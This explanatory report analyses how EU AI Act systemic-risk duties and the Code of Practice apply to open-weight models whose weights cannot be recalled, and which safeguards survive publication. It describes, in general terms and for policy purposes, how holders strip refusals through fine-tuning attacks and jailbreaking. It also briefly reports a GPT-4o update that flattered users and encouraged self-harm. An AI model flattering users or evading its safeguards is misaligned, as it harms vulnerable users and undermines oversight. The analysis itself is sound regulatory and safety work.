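# Applying EU systemic-risk duties to AI model weights that cannot be recalled

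## What do the EU duties require, and what does publishing weights take away?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots or recruitment tools. Chapter V sets separate rules for the large models on which companies build those applications. For the most capable models, it adds duties to reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

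Some companies keep such models on their own computers and offer access over the internet. Others publish the model, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. The duties are the same in both cases, but a company that has published its model has given up many of the usual means of fulfilling them.

### Models, systemic risk and providers

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers that its developer produces through training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware and change it by training it further. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, whatever the licence. The term is broader than "open source" as the Act uses it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence does not qualify as free and open-source if it limits use to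 research or requires companies with many users to make a separate agreement. A model under such a licence can still be open-weight. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Chapter V applies to general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many downstream applications, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The definition therefore covers models offered as free downloads as well as those offered as paid online services. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure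 of computing effort).

The stricter duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and users that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

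The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the rule of thumb above. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it, which may happen before training ends. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Open-weight providers cannot base this argument on safeguards, because the European Commission counts safeguards, whether in place or planned, only towards meeting the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

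The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. The Commission's examples include a first upload to a public repository for direct download. A company is still the provider if it uploads its model to someone else's repository or is based outside the EU. A developer that clearly and unequivocally excludes distribution and use in the EU is not the provider there. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider.

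### The four duties of Article 55

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, among many other changes. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reproduction of the official text by a non-profit organisation, does not touch Article 55. The current wording of that article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out in full, gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

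- Evaluate the model. The provider must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour from the model, so that it can identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these risks stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
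- Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information about them and about possible corrective measures. The report goes without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
- Ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

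The duty to mitigate covers a wide range of risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples the manipulation of people, offensive hacking, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The duty continues after release. Article 55 does not limit "use" to use through the provider's own service, and the Commission understands a model's lifecycle to run from the start of its main training run through its availability on the market and its use. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously over that whole period. The Commission asks for measures that are effective, adequate and proportionate, not for the removal of all risk.

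The Commission bases its definition of a serious incident on Article 3(49), the Act's definition for AI systems, which covers death, serious harm and other grave results. It counts any incident or malfunction of the model that leads directly or indirectly to such a result, and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights. *Recital 115*, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation of the Act, refers to incidents that "the development or use of the model" causes despite the provider's efforts to prevent them. On that wording, an incident on a computer the provider does not control can fall within the duty.

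The same recital explains that the cybersecurity duty concerns accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and calls for protection throughout the model's lifecycle only "if appropriate". Article 55 does not include that qualification.

The Act's open-source exemption does not remove any of these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of models with systemic risk must meet every obligation even if the model is open-source.

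### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Article 55 sets out the duties in broad terms and does not specify how to meet them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on) covers models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes commitments that run from a written risk framework before release to incident reports afterwards.

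Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standardisation bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Complying with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the obligations it covers, whereas adhering to the Code creates no such presumption and is evidence of compliance that is not conclusive. Signing still has practical advantages, because the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may treat those commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

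A provider that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects it to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. An open-weight provider that finds part of the Code unworkable can therefore decline to sign, but it must still satisfy Article 55, and the Commission will probably compare its measures with the Code's.

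The 2026 amendments changed the law around the Code in one respect. Article 56(6) now requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish its assessment. The paragraph no longer lets the Commission approve a code by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective or risk-mitigation measures, including a recall, and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until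 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models once they are on the market. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying it had written to more than thirty companies in all, a step that can precede formal investigations. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders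 cannot tell whether any open-weight provider has been asked how it monitors a model that runs on other people's machines.

### Which controls a provider loses

A company that hosts its model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers return the answers. Every use passes through the company's hands, which gives it several ways to intervene. Once other people hold the weights, most of these ways no longer reach them:

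| Control | On a model the provider hosts | On copies that others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Check who customers are and refuse some of them | None, beyond a check at the provider's own download page |
| Filtering | Screen requests and answers and block harmful ones | The provider can supply a filter, but the holder can switch it off |
| Logging | Record use and review it for signs of misuse | None; the provider receives no record |
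| Banning accounts | Cut off a user who breaks the rules | None; a licence can forbid the conduct but cannot stop it |
| Patching | Correct the model or its filters for all users at once | The provider can publish a corrected version, which holders may ignore |
| Rolling back | Put an earlier version back into service | None |
| Shutting down | End access for everybody | None |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside evaluation after the release found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to a previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by the time of the paper had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the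 main public repository for AI models. Casper and colleagues write that this release "was not reversible".

The rollback ended the exposure of every user of the service at once, though it did not undo anything that happened while the faulty update was live. If testers had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b after publication, OpenAI could have warned people and offered a replacement, but copies already downloaded would have kept the fault for as long as people used them. The comparison concerns OpenAI's options, and the paper does not suggest that gpt-oss-120b had a fault like GPT-4o's.

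Hosting alone does not make a model safe. Casper and colleagues note that users can trick hosted models into harmful answers too, and that researchers have broken safeguards through the further-training services that some companies sell. But a host can still respond when a safeguard fails. Anyone who holds published weights can also remove the safeguards by tampering, which means changing the weights or the model's internal workings, and can pass the result on. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have further trained specifically to disable safeguards. Publication also has a benefit relevant to the evaluation duty, because outside researchers can examine the model directly, as they did after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1.

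After publication, the provider still controls its download page, its next version and any hosted service it runs. Every control in the middle column of the table still works on that service, but only for the people who choose to use it. Other companies that host the same weights can also filter requests and keep logs, but the provider has no direct say over those controls.

The download page gives the provider some influence over how fast the model spreads. The provider can ask for identification before a download, and the European Commission accepts user verification as compatible even with a free and open-source licence, provided that it does not discriminate unfairly. But such a licence must also let recipients pass the model on, so the provider can check only people who download from that page. The provider can also take the page down later. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service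 can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

A provider can correct its mistakes in the next version by training a model with better safeguards, publishing it and recommending that everybody switch. Ordinary users may well switch, especially if the new model is also more capable, but somebody who keeps the old version because of the fault has no reason to.

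## How does the Code treat the decision to publish weights?

The Code has no separate rules for open-weight models. A signatory that publishes its weights makes the same ten commitments as one that keeps them on its own servers, and whether it publishes them is one factor among many in its risk assessment. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) mentions publicly downloadable weights in connection with safeguards, security and the monitoring of models after release. None of these passages forbids publication or excuses an open-weight provider from first assessing its model's risks.

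### Release as a source of risk

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory identifies the systemic risks it could cause and looks for their sources. The glossary defines a source as any factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or together with others. Appendix 1.3 sorts the possible sources into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances in which people obtain and use it. The thirteen entries in the last group, Appendix 1.3.3, include "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", meaning how easily someone can deliberately remove the model's safeguards.

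Publishing the weights affects several other entries on the list. More people can run the model, including people the provider would have turned away, and they can choose which tools it uses, how much computing power it gets and how closely to supervise it. But publication can also reduce two of the listed risk factors. It can make the model more transparent, and theft of the weights is no longer a concern once everybody can download them. The Code does not score these factors, so a signatory has to work out their combined effect for its own model.

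Appendix 1.2.2 lists six characteristics that help to show whether a risk is systemic. One is that the risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which refers to the lasting changes that a risk creates "once materialised", such as an epidemic. Published weights cannot be recalled either, but publishing them harms nobody by itself, so it does not materialise a risk in this sense.

An irreversible release can still fall under the entry indirectly. Suppose criminals use a published model to attack hospital computers, and the hospitals restore their systems within weeks. The damage looks reversible, but the criminals and everyone else who downloaded the model still have it, so the danger of further attacks remains. One could count that danger among the lasting changes. The Code's recitals give this reading some support, because they call for interpreting Appendix 1, in case of doubt, in light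 of the probability and severity of harm, and further attacks are more probable while the model is in circulation.

The choice between these readings makes little practical difference. The characteristics in Appendix 1.2 help a signatory decide which risks to assess, but the Code requires it to assess four regardless: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The fact that a release cannot be undone matters more in the next stages, when the signatory estimates these risks and decides how much margin for error it needs.

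### The assessment before release

In the full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or security measures and repeats the assessment. It must complete this process before it places the model on the market.

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory develops scenarios describing how each risk might come about. The signatory chooses their number and level of detail, provided that these are appropriate. For a published model, an appropriate set would surely include somebody who downloads the weights, removes the safeguards on rented hardware and works unobserved. Leaving this scenario out would also weaken the later tests, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the misusers in the scenarios could. If the scenarios include only people typing into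 the provider's website, testers need only match what those people can do.

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a label such as "moderate", a position in a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros. The Code does not specify what period the estimate should cover, and the period makes a large difference for open weights. Suppose a model carries a 1% chance of disastrous misuse in each year that people can use it. The chance of at least one disaster is about 2% if the provider hosts the model and retires it after two years, but nearly 10% if copies of published weights remain in use for ten years.

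In reality the yearly risk would change. It could rise as people find better ways to use the model, or fall as defenders adapt and newer models replace it. A provider can only guess at these trends, but an estimate for the first year alone leaves out most of the period in which the copies will exist.

Under Measure 4.1, each signatory must define how much risk it will accept. For every identified risk, it sets measurable tiers, described mainly by the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory records the tiers in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out its methods, and explains there why its way of using them keeps risk acceptable. The Code does not set a common ceiling on risk.

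A model has the same capabilities whether its provider hosts it or publishes it, so tiers based on capabilities alone will not distinguish the two cases. The signatory can make its tiers reflect the method of release by adding risk estimates to them. It also has to consider the method of release when it describes the safeguards required at each tier, since some of these work only on a hosted service.

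The signatory must also add a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment; weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do; and safeguards that people circumvent or disable. All three affect hosted models too, but a host's margin can cover just the time it takes to notice a problem and respond, whereas the margin for a published model must last as long as the copies do. The Code gives no figure and does not draw this distinction, but it requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", and a signatory that used the same margin for both forms of release would have trouble explaining why.

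Measure 4.2 covers the decision to publish weights. The signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks from the model are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must first take measures to ensure that they are acceptable and will remain so, and then repeat the assessment. These measures can include holding the model back, restricting its availability, and withdrawing or recalling it, though withdrawal and recall do little about copies other people already have.

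For open weights, the requirement to look ahead is the more important half of this rule, because the provider has its best chance to prevent harm before publication. The text limits that requirement with the undefined word "soon". A danger that the provider can foresee arising within months clearly counts, but one it expects in four years may not, even though people will still be able to use the weights then. The general duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks has no such limit.

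A signatory that cannot justify publishing a model's weights might still be able to justify offering the model as a hosted service. Measure 5.1 suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

### Writing down when the justification would fail

The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must prepare before release and send to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also describe how the signatory reached its decision and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

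When one of those conditions fails for a hosted model, the provider can still limit access. Suppose a provider writes that its justification depends on a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons, and researchers then find a way around the filter. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report and reassess the model, and the provider can restrict the service while it works on a repair. The same requirements apply if the model's weights have been published, but the provider can no longer restrict the copies.

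An open-weight provider therefore has to consider how likely each condition is before it publishes. Someone will almost certainly remove a popular model's built-in refusals, given the thousands of deliberately altered models that Casper and colleagues counted. A justification that depended on those refusals would foreseeably fail, and Measure 4.2 would then be an obstacle to release. The provider needs a justification that holds without the refusals, for example by showing that the model still could not give serious help with an attack.

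Some conditions are harder to judge in advance. A new method of further training might give the model abilities that no test revealed, or someone might combine the model with a tool that does not yet exist. The provider can mention these possibilities in its report but can hardly estimate their probability. The safety margin is the only part of the Code that addresses how much unexplained risk the provider may accept.

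### Which versions count as the model

In the glossary of Samwald and colleagues, one model may have many versions, for instance with different further training, tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

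Developers commonly have a version of their model without safeguards for testing. A company that hosts its model can keep that version internal and offer the public only the one with safeguards, but the definition still requires it to assess both. For an open-weight provider, the version without safeguards also indicates what other people will soon have, because stripping the refusals from the published weights produces something close to it. Assessing only the published version would miss this.

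It is less clear whether a derivative, a model that someone else makes by modifying the published weights, is a "version" of the provider's model. The glossary does not specify who must make a version, and it defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors". On a wide reading, a popular derivative without safeguards would be part of the model that the provider has to assess. The rules on who is responsible for a modified model may support a narrower reading. The question has little practical effect before release, since no derivatives exist yet and the provider can predict what they will be like by using a version of its own model that has no safeguards.

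When the Code compares one model with another, it defines "model" more narrowly, as a single version. A provider that compares its model with an existing one therefore has to specify which version of each it means, and the result can depend on whether both have their safeguards in place.

### What the AI Office sees before release

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, so the AI Office may receive the report on the day of release. The signatory can provide the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any important changes the model makes to the wider risk landscape. The signatory can leave the test results, the description of the safeguards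 and the outside evaluators' reports for the full version.

The Code does not require providers to wait for the AI Office's approval or reply before releasing a model. If the office reads the full report three weeks after release and finds a serious mistake, the provider of a hosted model can still change or suspend the service. A model with published weights would by then have about two million downloads, at the rate of three million a month that Casper and colleagues reported for gpt-oss-120b. The AI Office could not bring those copies back under the provider's control by imposing new requirements.

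The AI Office gets some earlier notice, starting with the provider's notification about the compute threshold. Signatories must also finalise their Framework at least two weeks before release and then share it within five business days, so the office should have it about a week before the model is released. The Framework describes the signatory's tiers and general methods, but it does not have to include results for the new model or disclose whether the signatory intends to publish the weights.

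Outside experts can provide an earlier check. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, to test the model. For most risks, the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for designing and running the tests. The requirement for external evaluators has exceptions, including when a provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators cannot veto a release, but the provider must report whether and how it took their findings into account. If it found no evaluators, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

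One argument for this arrangement is that prior approval would be slow and would need a regulator with enough technical staff to judge each model by a deadline. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter worried about staffing even without such a system. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) reproduces, they supported raising the staff of the AI Office's safety unit to 100. The argument is stronger for hosted models, because the regulator can check the report afterwards and its corrections can still take effect.

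A signatory can narrow the gap voluntarily. Measure 7.7 sets only the latest date for sending the report, so a provider can send it a month earlier and discuss it with the AI Office. A provider could also offer the model as a hosted service first. The AI Office would then receive the report while the provider still had full control of the model, and the provider could wait for questions before publishing the weights.

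The second option raises the question of whether publishing the weights of a model already on the market requires a new assessment. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the earlier justification has become much weaker, for example because the model's "affordances" have changed. The Code does not define that word, but Appendix 1.3.3, whose heading covers model affordances and other sources of risk, lists release strategies. Publishing the weights also removes controls that the earlier justification may have relied on. There is therefore a good case that publication requires an update.

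It is less clear whether the provider must complete the update before publishing the weights. It must do so if publication counts as a "deliberate change to a model" that it makes available. One could argue that publication changes access to the model, not the model itself. On that reading, the provider could publish first and update the report within a reasonable time afterwards. That would be an odd result, since the Code requires a full assessment before a model first goes on the market and publication can increase the risk more than a modest upgrade does. The recitals say that the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk should guide interpretation, which favours completing the update before publication.

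### Using an existing model as a safe reference

Appendix 2 allows a signatory to do less work on a model it finds "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The signatory can then skip external evaluation before release, leave out certain public summaries, and, if the finding covers every identified risk, skip the regular six-monthly updates to the Model Report. It must still assess the model and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

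The reference model must meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The signatory must have enough insight into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

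The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model and must not foresee any materially different scenario for the risk in question. On relevant short benchmarks, the new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference between the models, including in affordances or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

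A signatory that uses another developer's public weights as a reference model can download them and run every test it likes, but access to the weights is not sufficient on its own. The Code presumes that a signatory has enough insight into its own models, and into those for which it has all the information that a full assessment would need, "including the model parameters". That information also includes facts such as how the developer trained the model and with what data, which developers who publish weights often keep to themselves. A signatory could still try to prove that it knew enough without the presumption, but it would then have to allow for the missing information with a wider safety margin.

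The other conditions can also be hard to meet. For a model published after July 2025, the signatory has to know that the other developer completed the full assessment and sent a Model Report to the AI Office. The signatory may be unable to find this out unless the developer publishes a summary or confirms it. Older models avoid this problem because the Code accepts their release date in place of an assessment, but they may fail the third condition. If people have removed the safeguards from an older open-weight model and used it for serious attacks, there are reasonable grounds to doubt that its risks are acceptable. Another developer's open weights can therefore serve as the reference only if the signatory can also document that the model meets these conditions.

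Using a hosted model as the reference for an open-weight release is even harder. Suppose a provider has offered one model through its own service for a year and now wants to publish the weights of a second model with equal or lower benchmark scores. The first model comes with filters, logs and account bans, none of which will apply to copies of the second. Publication also adds a new scenario in which somebody removes the safeguards from a private copy. The second model would probably not qualify as similarly safe, even though it is no more capable.

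### Marginal risk and accumulation

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If anybody can download a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, a second model with the same ability helps criminals very little. Supporters of the marginal approach hold that the decision to release a model should depend on what the release would change. Withholding the second model would deprive researchers and businesses of something useful and leave criminals no worse off. The Code's principle of proportionality, under which measures should match the risks, gives this argument some support.

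Some of a signatory's duties under the Code depend on how its model compares with others. Appendix 2 includes one such comparison, and a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one already available for download. But under Measures 4.1 and 4.2, which govern the decision to release, the test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and neither measure mentions other models.

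A provider could reply that harm people could have caused anyway does not stem from its model. The Code's description of the risk from chemical and biological weapons helps this argument, because it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. Whether a model lowers barriers depends on the baseline, and the Code does not choose one. A model might lower them considerably compared with a world without AI but hardly at all compared with models already on the market.

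If the baseline is whatever is public on the day of release, small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose every provider may publish a model that raises a certain risk by up to 5%, because an increase that small is considered immaterial. If ten releases each build on the last and raise the risk by the full 5%, it ends up about 63% higher than at the start. After fifteen releases it has more than doubled, even though each provider made an honest comparison and nobody decided that twice the original risk was acceptable.

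Open weights make this problem worse because the baseline rarely falls. A hosted model drops out of the baseline when its company shuts it down, but a published model stays available. Even a release that its provider regrets therefore makes the next one look less significant.

Supporters of the marginal approach argue that refusing the fifteenth release would not undo the first fourteen, and that it seems unfair to hold the last provider responsible for the total. This holds for the fifteenth release on its own, but the same reasoning would have justified every earlier release, so it cannot show that the overall rule is a good one. Using a baseline from a fixed date, or a limit that does not depend on other people's releases, would avoid the drift.

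The tiers in Measure 4.1 can provide such a limit. A tier based on capability stays the same when a competitor publishes a model, and a signatory that has promised extra safeguards at a given tier must apply them even if similar models are already public. But signatories write their own tiers and can revise them when they update their Frameworks. They must record the reasons for a revision and give the AI Office the new version, which makes gradual loosening easier to notice.

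Appendix 2 offers less protection against small increases adding up. A model that qualifies as similarly safe still goes through an assessment, and can apparently become the reference for the next model. Because the Code allows minor increases in capability, the last model in a series of comparisons could be much more capable than the first. The signatory must check each time that risk has not materially increased, but nothing requires it to compare the latest model with the first.

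A related argument is about which models the duties should cover. The chairs and vice-chairs said in their statement that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are hosted, as examples of the models concerned. They expected the compute threshold to catch hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

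If the Commission did so, a provider whose open-weight model was well behind the best hosted ones might escape the duties entirely. Yet that model could be the first with its abilities that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Its marginal risk is small relative to hosted models but may be large relative to other downloadable models. The chairs' request is a recommendation without legal force, and it does not address this difference.

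### How the drafts dealt with open release

The independent experts published three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025. The first, published on 14 November 2024, set out guiding principles for the later text, including that the Code would reflect the Act's exemptions for open-source providers (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). When the European Commission presented the third draft, it noted that these exemptions concern transparency.

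The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, followed in December 2024 and was much more detailed. According to its introductory drafting plan, commitments might need adapting to the different tools that providers have "where model weights are freely released". The draft already listed release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails as sources of risk. It also made several explicit allowances. For example, one performance indicator set a target for exploratory safety work of 10% of research hours for large companies and zero for providers that release only open-source models.

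The main differences between that draft and the final text, as far as they concern the decision to publish, are these:

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Harm that is very difficult or impossible to reverse | Lasting changes that a risk creates once it has materialised |
| Limits on risk | Every identified risk has a tier that counts as unacceptable, if need be on the assumption that safeguards are absent | At least one tier that the model has not reached; the signatory justifies what it accepts |
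| Staged release | A closed release before any open release, as an example | Withholding the weights at first, as an example |
| Taking a model out of use | A process for doing so "where not openly released" | Withdrawal or recall "as necessary", with no exception for open release |
| Benefits of release | Signatories may consider them in justifying their decision | No mention in the acceptance criteria or the reasons for proceeding |
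| Comparison with other models | Less need for external assessment if the model adds no risk beyond models on the EU market | No external evaluation if the model is similarly safe or safer than a specific reference model |

In March, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeated the statement about freely released weights almost word for word. It removed the performance indicators, including the special targets for open-source providers. It also introduced "safe originator models" as a factor in risk analysis, a forerunner of the reference models in Appendix 2. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the draft, welcomed some of the changes but objected to the choice of two categories of systemic risk and to weaker transparency requirements, which it considered a concern for smaller organisations.

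The final Code no longer contains the statement about adapting commitments for freely released weights. That statement was part of a plan for how the drafters intended to work, which the final Code does not include, so the statement's removal does not prove that they changed their minds. Measure 5.1 keeps part of the idea by requiring safeguards to take account of the release and distribution strategy.

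Other changes have more practical effect. The second draft acknowledged that a provider could not take a published model out of use, and exempted it from planning to do so. The final text lists withdrawal and recall for every model, so an open-weight provider can only partly fulfil the commitment. The final text is also stricter about comparisons. Under the second draft, a provider could compare its model with those on the EU market in general, but it now needs a specific reference model that it knows a great deal about.

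The benefits of release also no longer count in the decision. The second draft encouraged signatories to consider them when justifying deployment, and its drafting plan acknowledged that open-source models had contributed to the development of safe AI. A provider that publishes its weights can still explain in its Model Report how outside scrutiny will help to find and correct faults, because that is an argument about risk. But the final text gives it no way to weigh the model's usefulness to universities and small companies against an otherwise unacceptable risk.

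## Which safeguards survive publication, and how are they tested?

A signatory that wants to justify an open release can count only on safeguards that still work on other people's computers. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the July 2025 text, gives the Code's main rule on this, Measure 5.1, in full. The measure requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the signatory must choose them "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The Code's two examples of adversarial pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers despite its safeguards. A fine-tuning attack is a form of tampering in which somebody trains the finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples.

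### What Measure 5.1 demands

The Code does not specify how long a safeguard must hold out, or against whom. But Measure 5.1 is part of Commitment 5, which requires safeguards to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable, so how strong a safeguard must be depends on how much the signatory relies on it.

The Code's wording on release strategy is better read as holding open-weight providers to the same standard as others, even though they cannot run filters on computers they do not control. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose, which is acceptable risk, whatever the form of release. For published weights, taking the release strategy into account means assuming that somebody will carry out a fine-tuning attack and that the provider will not see it happen.

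Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safeguards and makes none of them compulsory. Publication affects them very differently:

| Safeguard in Measure 5.1 | After publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs | Works only while the provider hosts | The filter runs alongside the model, and a holder can leave it out |
| Staging access, for instance by vetting users or withholding the weights at first | Works only while the provider hosts | Publication ends the staging |
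| Training the model to refuse requests or answer unhelpfully | Holders can remove it | Further training reverses it |
| Offering tools that help others reduce the risks | Holders can remove it | Nobody has to use the tools |
| High-assurance quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour | Holders can remove it | A guarantee covers the weights as published, and tampering changes them |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as identifying models | Holders can remove it | A holder can run the model without the identification |
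| Emerging techniques, such as making the model's reasoning transparent | Holders can remove most of it | Whoever runs the model decides whether anyone checks the reasoning |
| Filtering and cleaning the training data | Lasts, within limits | A holder cannot unlock knowledge that the model never acquired, but can try to teach it |

Removable safeguards still have some use because many people run a model as they find it, and Casper and colleagues consider filters very valuable as companions to published weights. These safeguards help a hospital or school that wants a well-behaved model, but they do little against somebody who intends harm. The same is true of labels that mark text or images as AI-made. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that people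 who run published weights can remove or bypass any built-in labelling. This makes disinformation and deepfakes harder to recognise and weakens one of the more obvious defences against harmful manipulation.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers then use much less data in post-training to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Post-training leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes the refusals can access it.

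In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training text before pretraining. An attacker must then supply the missing knowledge, which should be harder than unlocking knowledge the model already has.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and the same design, so any difference between them should come from the filtering.

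The filter had two stages. The first used a list of key terms, drawn from 24,453 documents on relevant biology, to flag suspicious documents, and more than nine in ten documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, could then judge the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text.

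The team measured what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, which are harmless in themselves but correlate with dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random choice among four options. The team therefore kept only the questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

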